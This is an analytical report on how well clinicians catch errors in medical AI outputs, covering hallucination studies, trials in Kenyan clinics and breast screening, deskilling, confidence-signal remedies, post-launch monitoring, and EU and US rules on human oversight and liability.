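In a check of five summaries, physicians disagreed with the detector on about 3% of claims. The true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all those disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also too few to establish how well the detector works on the other summaries.

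| Source | Reported rate | Share of what | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% hallucinated | Sentences in the AI notes | Doctors with the transcript |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% omitted | Sentences in the consultations | Doctors with the transcript |
| Yesil Science | 11.79% hallucinated | Separate claims in the summaries | Automated detector |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 3.4% contained a hallucination | Whole AI responses | Physicians reading the records |

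The rate in the first row is probably higher than the rate in the last when both are measured per document, although it looks lower in the table. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations were spread randomly across sentences, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one, ten times the Kenyan rate. The true share would be lower if several hallucinations tended to occur in the same note.

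The Mount Sinai tool also had a harder task, because it summarised a long record rather than one conversation. On average it used only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a lot, so the tool may have missed less than 94% of the useful information, but a reviewer can't tell from the summary what the unused notes contained. When the researchers had the tool generate 385 summaries a second time, only 38% of the pairs had the same meaning. Of the clinicians surveyed, 46% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

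### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence on AI advice in routine care comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. In 2024 Penda added a button to its record system that sent the visit notes to GPT-4o and returned its advice.

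Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. The advice was usually good, but in 115 cases (7.8%) it contained something potentially harmful. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful part in 25 of those cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48 (42%).

In about 480 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that the model's advice could have reduced. Clinicians acted on the advice in 118 of these visits, about 25%. The paper gives 22% because it also counts 58 visits without clearly helpful advice. Clinicians appeared more than twice as likely to follow bad advice as good advice.

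But following bad advice often required no action. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by leaving the notes alone, whereas good advice usually required a change. Clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all visits. Many of the harmful recommendations may therefore have been errors that the clinician made first and the model failed to correct.

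The severity ratings were also uneven, since one reviewer supplied 10 of the 37 serious cases. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The model reduced a risk in 118 visits, and its harmful advice reached the final notes in 67, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients were better off.

Physicians also fail to use good advice on harder problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans for stored cases. On a 100-point scale, plans written with an AI system scored about 13 points higher than those written without it, but the system's own plans scored another 19 points higher. The scores measured how many of an expert panel's requirements each plan covered, a measure that may favour a system built to be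 thorough.

A randomised trial at Penda then tested whether the advice helped patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the software, which checked their notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

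Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group did worse in the raw results and better in the adjusted ones, probably because the mix of AI and control patients varied between clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. If that clinic had a higher failure rate than average, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was.

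The trial's estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures to one more per 1,000 patients, which is fairly strong evidence against a large increase. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare properly (14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group), and detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients. Expert reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group.

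The researchers separately examined 1,000 red alerts, which warned of critical problems in a clinician's notes. Experts rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But in 716 cases, they judged that the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice fully, partly or not at all was unjustified. Only 82 alerts had advice rated neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice, which clinicians had presumably ignored or only partly followed. With this software, clinicians rejected correct outputs much more often than they accepted wrong ones.

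That count leaves out errors of omission. If the software had shown green for a patient with an unrecognised emergency, the case would not have been among the red alerts.

The trial also had no group in which the AI acted alone, so it can't show how much the clinicians' review contributed. There is little other evidence on patients in primary care. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 systematic review, included 11 studies, and only five of them reported patient outcomes.

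### Breast screening and heart scans

AI has stronger evidence of benefit in breast screening. The largest randomised trial, MASAI, included about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms, and one read the rest. The radiologists saw the software's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

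Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5%. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, covered interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that screening with the software was not meaningfully worse.

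Interval cancers are valuable evidence because some are tumours that both the software and the radiologist missed, although others grew too recently to have been visible. Few other uses of medical AI have such a systematic way of finding errors that survived review. The risk of missing a cancer was greatest when the software scored it as low-risk, because the scan then got one reader instead of two. Apparently this did not lead to more missed cancers overall.

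This is compatible with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who deliberately made wrong suggestions common. As in the Kenyan trial, no group relied on the software alone, so the result doesn't show how many software errors the radiologists caught.

AI ECHO INSIGHT, a trial of heart ultrasound, also had encouraging results. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that AI interpretations were noninferior to human ones, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. AI assistance also made reports more consistent. The cardiologists who reviewed the drafts could not tell which came from the AI.

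That last result suggests the drafts were good, but it also means that cardiologists couldn't use a draft's style to decide when to be suspicious. If they missed errors, their opinion of AI probably wasn't the reason, since they didn't know which drafts it had written. In routine use they would know, and might trust the drafts more or less than they did in the trial.

### Loss of skill

A hospital whose clinicians are good at catching errors can gradually lose that protection. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), mentioned in the theory section. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps on screen during the examination.

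The researchers compared examinations done without the software before and after it was introduced. In the three months before, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points.

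The study can't show that the software caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Rushed doctors may find fewer adenomas.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, less than the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Such software raises detection in most trials, so either the doctors' own performance fell by more than the software could make up for, or something else about the patients or the clinics had changed.

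Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for a box to appear on the screen instead of searching every fold of the bowel. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but it would have the same effect on a patient whose adenoma the software missed.

If the effect is real, it would lower the detection rate wherever catching an error depends on seeing something the software missed. If that rate fell by one-fifth, a reviewer who used to catch 40% of the software's misses would catch about 32%. The hospital might not notice, because results would still look good on the cases the software gets right. The decline would become obvious only when the software failed or someone tested the doctors without it.

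Software that explains its advice might teach clinicians something. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, but they also raise the possibility of designing software that improves those skills. Their trial enrolled patients for only three months and did not test the clinical officers without the AI afterwards, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

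### A surgical device and the limits of incident reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. This matters because the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, runs close by. In 2021 the manufacturer added machine-learning software that maps the anatomy. *When the Safeguard Fails*, a blog post by rawveg, summarises lawsuits and a Reuters investigation of what followed.

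One patient alleges in a lawsuit that the system "misled and misdirected" her surgeon during an operation in Texas in June 2022, that her carotid artery was injured, and that she had a stroke. Eleven months later, another of the surgeon's patients reportedly had a similar injury and a stroke during the same procedure with the same device. These accounts don't establish that the software showed the wrong position or that a software error caused either injury.

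Reuters documented a rise in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Before the AI was added to the device, the agency had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the four years afterwards, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, including at least ten injuries. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that problems became more frequent per use, because surgeons may have used the device more often and news of the lawsuits may have prompted more reports. It also doesn't show that the AI, rather than some other part of the device, was responsible.

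Suppose a report says only that an artery was injured while a surgeon was using the device. The surgeon may have followed a display that was wrong. The surgeon may have noticed that the display didn't match the camera view and continued anyway. Or the display may have been right and the surgeon's hand slipped. Only in the first case did the surgeon fail to detect a wrong output. To identify that case, an investigator would need a recording of the screen and an account of what the surgeon believed.

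Such evidence is often missing for written outputs too. If a hospital keeps only the signed note, nobody can later tell whether a false sentence came from the AI or the doctor. The people involved also have reasons to give different accounts of an error. A surgeon facing a lawsuit may benefit from blaming the device, and its manufacturer from blaming the surgeon. A doctor who signed a false AI draft has a reason not to report it, because doing so means admitting their own mistake.

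Most missed errors will never lead to a report, because the clinician who missed the error doesn't know about it. The false diabetes diagnosis in London was discovered only because a nurse questioned it while taking blood. If a wrong summary leads to a slightly worse choice of drug, the patient and the doctor may both blame the disease. Errors that clinicians catch are also unlikely to be reported, since correcting a draft is part of the job. Dividing reported failures by outputs therefore gives neither the software's error rate nor the reviewer's detection rate.

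Reporting can also decline as a system becomes familiar. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a language-model assistant that a European university hospital piloted with 28 physicians for one month. The hospital then made it available to all its clinicians, and 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations over five months. They gave less feedback than the pilot users had. Yuksel attributes this to routine use making people less likely to report, though a manager could mistake it for a fall in errors. The paper recommends automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

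Recall data have a similar limitation. According to rawveg, Reuters counted 182 recalls involving 60 of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of approval. These figures show that faults often emerge soon after a product reaches hospitals, but they do not measure how many of those faults clinicians had already noticed and worked around, or how many had affected patients without anyone realising.

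## Trials of ways to catch more errors

A remedy that only makes clinicians more suspicious can do harm. The hypothetical reviewer in the theory section catches 40% of wrong outputs and overturns 3% of correct ones, so review raises the error rate of software that is wrong 5% of the time to 5.85%. If a warning doubled both of the reviewer's rates, the error rate would rise further, to 6.7%, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. If it doubled only the detection rate, the error rate would fall to 3.85%. A useful remedy has to help clinicians tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and to show that it does, researchers have to count both the wrong outputs clinicians catch and the correct ones they overturn.

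Some obvious remedies have had disappointing results. Cognitive forcing did not help with heart sounds, heatmaps made little difference with X-rays, and the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial were still prone to error after 20 hours of AI training. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that depending on clinicians' vigilance is a mistake, and proposes designing the software so that clinicians catch more errors with the vigilance they have.

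### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi's group then tested a design of this kind. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes. Each vignette came with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. The recommendations were prepared in advance and were the same for everyone, so skill at writing prompts made no difference.

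The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a rating of each recommendation, shown as both a number and a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registry entry, the rating came from three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each scored its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the scores. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three scores were 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90%, scores of 95%, 95% and 65% would average 85% and give a red light, even though two of the scores were above 90%. Three scores of 95% would give an orange light.

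The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Under the planned scoring rules, published on a website that lists clinical trials (Syfrah, 2026), the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one 9, while each plausible alternative, correct finding or good next step earned at most one. Much of the gain therefore probably came from physicians naming the right disease more often. In the research group's first trial, planted errors had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the signal may recover roughly half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and the confidence interval is wide.

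The 7.6 points are an average over sound and faulty recommendations, so very different effects could produce the same average. The table gives three possibilities and what each would mean in a hospital where the advice is wrong 10% of the time instead of 50%.

| Change in score with faulty advice | Change in score with sound advice | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
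| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

In the first row, the lights also encourage physicians to use good advice, which they often leave unused. In the last row, the lights make physicians reject more advice, both good and bad. This looks like a success when half the advice is wrong but does harm when most of it is right. Separate scores for good and bad advice would show which row is closest to the truth.

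A signal that directs doctors' attention to errors can help them catch more without spending more time reading. Suppose a doctor has 100 minutes to check 100 drafts, five of which contain one error each. At one minute per draft, the doctor catches 40% of the errors, or two. Then a red light is added that marks 20 of the drafts. The doctor spends three minutes on each marked draft and 30 seconds on each of the rest, catching 70% of errors with the longer check and 20% with the shorter one. If the light marks four of the five drafts with errors, the doctor catches three errors. If it marks only two of them, the doctor catches two, the same as without the light. If it marked drafts at random, it would mark one draft with an error on average, and the doctor would catch 1.5 errors, fewer than without the light.

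The signal is least useful when the models share an error. Suppose each of the three models is fully confident in 20% of wrong recommendations. If their lapses are independent, all three are fully confident, and give a green light, in only 0.8% of wrong recommendations. If half of each model's lapses have a shared cause, such as a false record, the figure is just over 10%. In the invented case of the woman who never took amlodipine, any model given her drug list would probably rate the recommendation as sensible, so her doctor could see a green light beside advice based on a false entry.

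Models can also share errors because they learned from similar text, and one of the three judges, GPT-5.1, was the model that had given the advice. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made, which made the test easier. It may well rate its own mistakes as correct, so I expect the signal to catch fewer natural errors than planted ones.

The trial tested the reminder about accuracy and the light only together, so either might have worked alone. It had no group without AI. Physicians worked on vignettes in a single session, where errors were common and the lights were new. After months of green lights on good advice, they might stop reading anything marked green, which would be automation bias towards the light. Physicians have only one more thing to look at, but the hospital has to run three more models for every recommendation.

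### Who answers first

Another remedy changes the order of work. It followed from the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores on vignettes, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that part of the gap might be explained by prompting, because they had refined the model's prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own.

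Everett, Bunning and colleagues took up that suggestion in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial of 70 US physicians that earlier sections cited for the AI's tendency to repeat a physician's diagnoses. They instructed GPT-4 to work in a fixed sequence. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. For 27 physicians, the AI gave its analysis first. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

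Both trials used the same vignettes and scoring scheme. Goh and colleagues' figures are medians, and Everett and colleagues' are mostly averages.

| Who diagnosed | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87–90% |

Everett and colleagues give the AI's own score as 87% in one place and 90% in another, neither statistically different from the scores of physicians who used it. They credit the design of the collaboration for the improvement over the earlier trial, since the AI alone did no better than before. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned physicians to the plain chatbot or the structured version. The physicians in the later trial were also more used to such software. About 9% had never used generative AI, compared with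 20% of those given the model in the earlier trial.

The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, not from a separate group, so some of their improvement could have come from taking another look at the case. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one point out of four. More than four cases improved for each one that got worse, which is a good ratio, but the AI was usually right.

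The order made no clear difference to the overall score. The group that saw the AI's answers first scored 3 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, it scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that the AI-first order is safer, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so a physician could do well simply by following the AI. They suspect that the AI's answers are more persuasive when they come first. If the AI had been wrong in half the cases, that persuasiveness could have made the AI-first group score lower.

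When physicians answered first, their answers influenced the AI, even though its instructions were to analyse the case before considering the physician's views. The AI's supposedly independent analysis included all of the physician's proposed next steps in 52% of sampled cases when the AI had seen those steps, and in 24% when it had not. It would be more reliable for the software to withhold the physician's answer until the AI had finished its analysis.

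The AI-first physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case and the others 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions raises the second average to 723 seconds. The resulting difference of 92 seconds per case adds up to about half an hour over 20 patients, which is a lot of time for a benefit that no one has yet demonstrated. The evidence for this remedy, like that for the traffic light, comes only from vignettes.

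### When the AI system is the better diagnostician

In both trials, the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. EMJ's *Advanced AI Language Model Outperforms Physicians in Reasoning Tasks* summarises a larger comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. A language model gave the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in up to 81.6% of real emergency department cases at hospital admission, and it outperformed attending physicians at several stages. Its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available.

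The last result is compatible with the evaluation by Rao and colleagues, which found models weak at the early stage of diagnosis. Doctors also do poorly when they have little information, so a model can be weak at this stage and still do better than they do.

If a system is right 81.6% of the time, a reviewer must be at least 4.4 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a correct one to avoid lowering accuracy, even if the reviewer always finds the right replacement. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 70% of such cases, with errors independent of the model's. The doctor would be right and the model wrong in about 13% of cases, and the model would be right and the doctor wrong in about 24%. Always deferring to the model would give 81.6% accuracy, and always overruling it when they disagree would give 70%. The doctor can improve on 81.6% only by recognising the disagreements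 in which the doctor is right.

Clinicians can't identify those cases from a general feeling of being right, but they might if they have a fact that the model lacked. According to EMJ, such evaluations rely mostly on text, while clinical decisions also depend on images and physical examination, which remain difficult for current systems. When the model diagnoses better than the clinician, it makes more sense for the clinician to check its information than to repeat its reasoning. The clinician can ask whether the patient takes the drug, look at the rash, or notice that the history belongs to somebody else. The nurse who questioned the London patient's diabetes did this without needing to be a better diagnostician than the software.

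Having clinicians check only the model's inputs would be a narrower form of oversight than most people have in mind. A model can still reason badly from good information, and a clinician who has stopped forming independent diagnoses may eventually be unable to notice. None of these comparisons tested this approach, so its value is unknown.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as the experimenters did. Software would occasionally insert a known mistake into a draft or a risk score and record whether the reviewer noticed. If the true detection rate were 40%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 planted errors and about 7 with 200. That is precise enough to assess a department, but few individual doctors would see enough planted errors for the hospital to judge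 them fairly.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In the children's emergency department described earlier, clinicians fixed most unsupported statements but only about a quarter of wrongly expanded abbreviations, so an audit that planted only one kind would give a misleading estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. The hospital also needs to know how often reviewers change or reject outputs that were already correct. An audit that rewards staff for catching planted errors but doesn't count wrong overrides would encourage them to reject too much.

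A reviewer who misses a planted error would sign it into a patient's record, so the software would have to intercept every planted error at signing and restore the original text. This could also help the reviewer, who would learn immediately about a missed error, which seldom happens in ordinary practice. Planting errors makes errors more common, and people seem to miss rare targets disproportionately often. The detection rate might therefore rise during the audit and fall again when it stopped.

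Trials can instead use natural errors and compare raw drafts with signed records, as the emergency department trial did. This puts no patient at risk, but it takes more work as the software improves. Estimating a detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 95 errors. The emergency department's drafts contained 44 errors in 58 documents, so about 125 drafts would be enough. At five minutes per draft, auditors would need about ten hours. If the software made one error in every 20 drafts, they would need 1,900 drafts and nearly 160 hours. The number of planted errors needed for the same precision would not change.

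Some hospitals study the cases where the clinician and the software disagreed. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how a trust in Britain's National Health Service did this while introducing fracture-detection software, then used the results to write a checklist for later projects. Finding errors this way takes little effort, because when the question is whether a bone is broken, every disagreement includes at least one wrong answer. But it misses the errors that both make, so an audit also needs to check a sample of agreements against something neither the clinician nor the software used, such as a later scan.

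### Tracking results by patient group

These methods still depend on someone recognising an error in a single case, so they can miss algorithmic bias. Overall accuracy can hide it too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it gets worse for one hospital, one generation of equipment or one group of patients. Suppose a system misses disease in 10% of the patients who have it, and that rate then doubles in a group that makes up a tenth of those patients. The overall rate rises only to 11%, which a manager could easily put down to chance.

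*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals decide in advance what would count as a problem, such as an unacceptable disparity between groups or a clinically important missed case. This is sensible, because a hospital that sets its limits after seeing the results can choose limits that let it carry on. But limits produce false alarms. A hospital that checks ten groups every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each group's check, should expect to investigate about six false alarms a year.

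Real data are usually noisy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives the example of software for diagnosing COVID-19 that scored about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score for different parts of that period ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. An analyst who saw only the drop to 0.66 might have suspended the software even though it was working as well as ever.

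Tracking doesn't raise clinicians' detection rates or add wrong overrides. It creates work for analysts and for whoever has to find out what happened to patients with negative results. There is little evidence for particular methods. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources and found that a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found one guideline, which gave little advice on what to measure or how to analyse it.

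### Letting the system abstain

Software could also withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong, so that it doesn't mislead the clinician. In the PulmoFoundation trial, all 120 readings with a wrong prediction fell in the lowest of three confidence groups. If the software had withheld its predictions for that group, pathologists would have seen no wrong ones, but they would also have had no prediction for 37% of the readings.

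Pathologists would also have lost about 1,830 correct predictions. Even in its least confident group, the model was right about 94% of the time, whereas pathologists working without it were right in 83% of all readings and probably in a smaller share of these. Withholding the predictions would therefore have protected pathologists from a few wrong ones but left them to make many more errors of their own. Showing the prediction with a clear sign of low confidence seems better, although the trial didn't test this. The model made no errors in the other two groups, but they covered only about 415 cases, so its true error rate there could still be as high as 0.7%.

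Abstention makes more sense when the software acts rather than advises. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, from providing information to managing care adaptively. At the middle level, the software prepares orders, and a clinician must approve each one before it takes effect. Liu and Liu suggest that software should drop to a lower level, or stop, when the conditions for its safe use no longer hold. For example, a program that normally prepares prescriptions might only offer advice if the patient's kidney results were missing.

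This is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say their examples don't establish that it is safe. It would work best for problems the software can detect, such as a missing result. A false result looks complete, so the software would carry on. Abstaining also returns cases to the clinician, often the hardest ones, and a hospital that has cut staff because of the software may have nobody free to take them.

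### What happens after launch

Most of these checks need people to keep working on a system long after its introduction. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The article doesn't give the review's authors or journal, so readers can't use it to find the review or check how the studies were chosen and what counted as a formal mechanism.

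None of the 12 studies described a way for doctors' observations to reach the people responsible for the system. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which goes further than this finding. A study can leave out a reporting mechanism that the hospital has, particularly if the researchers stopped writing soon after launch. Doctors in those hospitals may also have kept reviewing every output. Even if the 12 studies covered a random sample of deployments, up to about 22% of all deployments could have such a mechanism.

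In a national sample cited by *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those did not check continuously for a decline in performance. These figures don't show whether the clinicians who see the errors take part in the monitoring.

Lack of time is the most likely reason. BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that clinicians expected to oversee AI are already at the limits of their time and attention. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that the effort should match the risk. A later audit might be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnoses and treatments need to be checked before anyone acts on them. This would free some time, but hospitals would have to judge the risk by where an output ends up. In London, an AI system used for the seemingly administrative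 task of summarising incoming letters gave a healthy man a false diagnosis of diabetes.

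## Rules that rely on the clinician's review

Much of the law on medical AI relies on clinicians to review the AI's outputs, whether or not they have the time. The rules describe what a reviewer should be able to do but seldom require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch or how many correct ones they overturn.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies most AI that helps diagnose or treat patients as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's main rule on human oversight, as amended in July 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

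A developer can show that a stop button works by pressing it, but it is much less clear how to show that an overseer can remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual might be enough, though warnings were only partly effective in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a system could apparently comply even if its overseers missed most of its errors.

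Article 14 of the Act requires a second reviewer only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, and not for a cancer diagnosis. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and use representative input data. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

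Article 26 doesn't define competence by results, so a hospital could point to a training course as evidence of it, although the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study were still prone to error. *Beyond Automation* argues that meaningful oversight also requires independent judgement, which Article 26 doesn't mention. The duty to use representative data seems to concern the range of patients, so a hospital could fulfil it and still give the system a record containing a false diagnosis.

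These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the date for the high-risk rules, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the date for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, which may include some triage software.

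The Commission could also reduce the duties for medical devices before they apply. The new regulation lets it limit the Act's requirements where product law already provides equivalent protection, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the products affected.

The delay gives hospitals time they appear to need. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. But the same regulation weakened a duty meant to prepare staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, whereas they now have to take measures to support that understanding. A hospital can do this without checking whether its staff have learned anything.

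### American rules on decision support

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can help determine whether the FDA regulates the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The FDA's guidance, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, accordingly expects products to let clinicians "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment". Software that analyses scans can't use this exemption.

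This condition concerns what the software shows, but a clinician can see the basis for a recommendation and still be unable to tell that the recommendation is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians accepted some wrong answers even when they were shown real source passages.

The condition protects least against shared errors. In the invented amlodipine case, the false prescription would have looked like every other fact behind the recommendation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has raised a similar problem. The AMA warns that an AI system may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician may be unable to verify those inputs.

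According to Bettelheim, the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and not to impose monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk. Any new device framework would still not cover software that doesn't count as a device.

### Who answers for a missed error

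State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. In April 2024 their federation published a policy, quoted by Ashoo, which states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. The policy also states that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but it still requires the physician to interpret the output and justify the decision.

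A developer can use the clinician's role as a defence against liability. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A court can reach that result without asking how often doctors would notice the tool's mistakes.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe a similar situation in Britain in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that a clinician can absorb legal blame, as a heat sink absorbs heat, despite having little control over the software. Guidance from NHS England leaves the final decision to a health professional, who may be legally accountable for it. Developers also have a commercial reason to favour this arrangement, because a product that supports a clinician's decision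 reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one that makes the diagnosis.

The clinician is also the easiest party to sue. To succeed against a manufacturer, a patient has to find and prove a defect in software that even its users can't inspect. Lawton and colleagues add that in England and Wales, software supplied without hardware did not seem to count as a product under the relevant law. A claim against the doctor requires less evidence. The hospital usually pays, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault.

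### The case against relying on individual clinicians

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators rely too heavily on a "human in the loop". According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his article, most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate AI. Federal rules leave some faults for hospitals to find, and hospitals without the staff to test software leave those faults to clinicians. The least-funded hospitals therefore depend most on their clinicians to catch them, and those clinicians tend to be the most rushed.

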